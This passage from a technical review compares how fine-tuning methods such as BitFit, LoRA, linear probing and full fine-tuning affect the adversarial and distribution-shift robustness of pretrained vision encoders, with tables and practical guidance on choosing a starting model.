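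Comparing linear probing with full fine-tuning in ordinary training is also a low-compute way to predict whether adversarial linear probing will do well. Across 51 models on five datasets, the relative accuracy of the two methods in ordinary training had a correlation of 0.896 with the robustness of adversarial linear probing relative to adversarial full fine-tuning. If an ordinary probe nearly matches ordinary full fine-tuning on clean images, the frozen features suit the task, and an adversarial probe is worth trying.

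### Robustness during ordinary fine-tuning

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured robustness repeatedly during adaptation, not only at the end. They adapted a standard ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21K, using seven methods without adversarial training, and tested it with a 15-step attack at the small radius of 1/255. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy with several methods rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10%. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps.

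Early fine-tuning steps may fit the new parameters to features from pretraining, while later steps may add fragile features that raise clean accuracy. The pattern held across all the methods, so stopping early can preserve some robustness but lose some clean accuracy.

To compare the methods, the team plotted every checkpoint's clean and robust accuracy and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs. A model with perfect accuracy on both would score 1.

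| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit (bias terms only) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter (compressed adapters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter suits complex ones. The evidence for Compacter is weak, because it leads BitFit by only 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets. BitFit's lead on the CIFAR datasets is much clearer. The abstract also gives Compacter's lead over the average method on Caltech-256 as 57.5%, but the areas in the table give 24% for Caltech-256 and 57.5% for Stanford Dogs.

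They also fine-tuned models on one style of image in DomainNet, such as clip art, and tested them on five others. Accuracy on the other styles rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, without the sharp fall seen under attack. Linear probing did worst, at about 61%, and full fine-tuning did best, at about 73%. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite order on most of their shifts. The two studies used different starting models and datasets, so it is hard to tell which difference reversed the result.

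None of these models started out robust, and the team leaves adversarially trained models to future work. Robustness may rise and fall differently when the pretrained features already resist attacks. The CIFAR-100 encoder's fall to 3.9% suggests that long ordinary fine-tuning can remove inherited robustness too.

### Which start for which adaptation

The table assumes that a robust start exists for the right kind of image, which is often not the case outside ordinary photographs.

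| Adaptation | If attacks are not a concern | If attacks are a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot or in-context learning | Standard start | Robust start, since no weights change afterwards |
| Linear probing | Robust start with a small radius, or a larger one for low-resolution images | Robust start, if its features move little on the new images |
| LoRA, adapters or bias terms | Standard start, unless a trial favours a robust one | Robust start and adversarial training |
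| Full fine-tuning | Either, with perhaps a point to gain from a small radius | Robust start, with a head from adversarial linear probing |

The evidence for starting from an adversarially trained model for in-context learning comes from small transformers trained for the purpose, not from large commercial models. The clean-accuracy experiments tested only probing and full fine-tuning, not LoRA or similar methods. For those methods, when attacks aren't a concern, a standard model is the default only because it takes less compute to train.

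If no suitable robust pretrained model exists, full adversarial fine-tuning is the best of the six methods for resisting attacks, though it takes much more compute than training a small part of the network. For blur and noise, adversarially fine-tuning a standard pretrained model helped more than adversarial pretraining did.

A pathology laboratory that wants to keep its encoder frozen can first test the encoder's robustness on its own slides without using diagnoses. It can run an adversarial attack on a few hundred patches, measure how far their features move, and compare that distance with the result of the same attack on the encoder's pretraining images. If the patch features move ten times as far, as the features of CIFAR images did in the ImageNet encoder, the laboratory should train the encoder for robustness on slides before training a probe.
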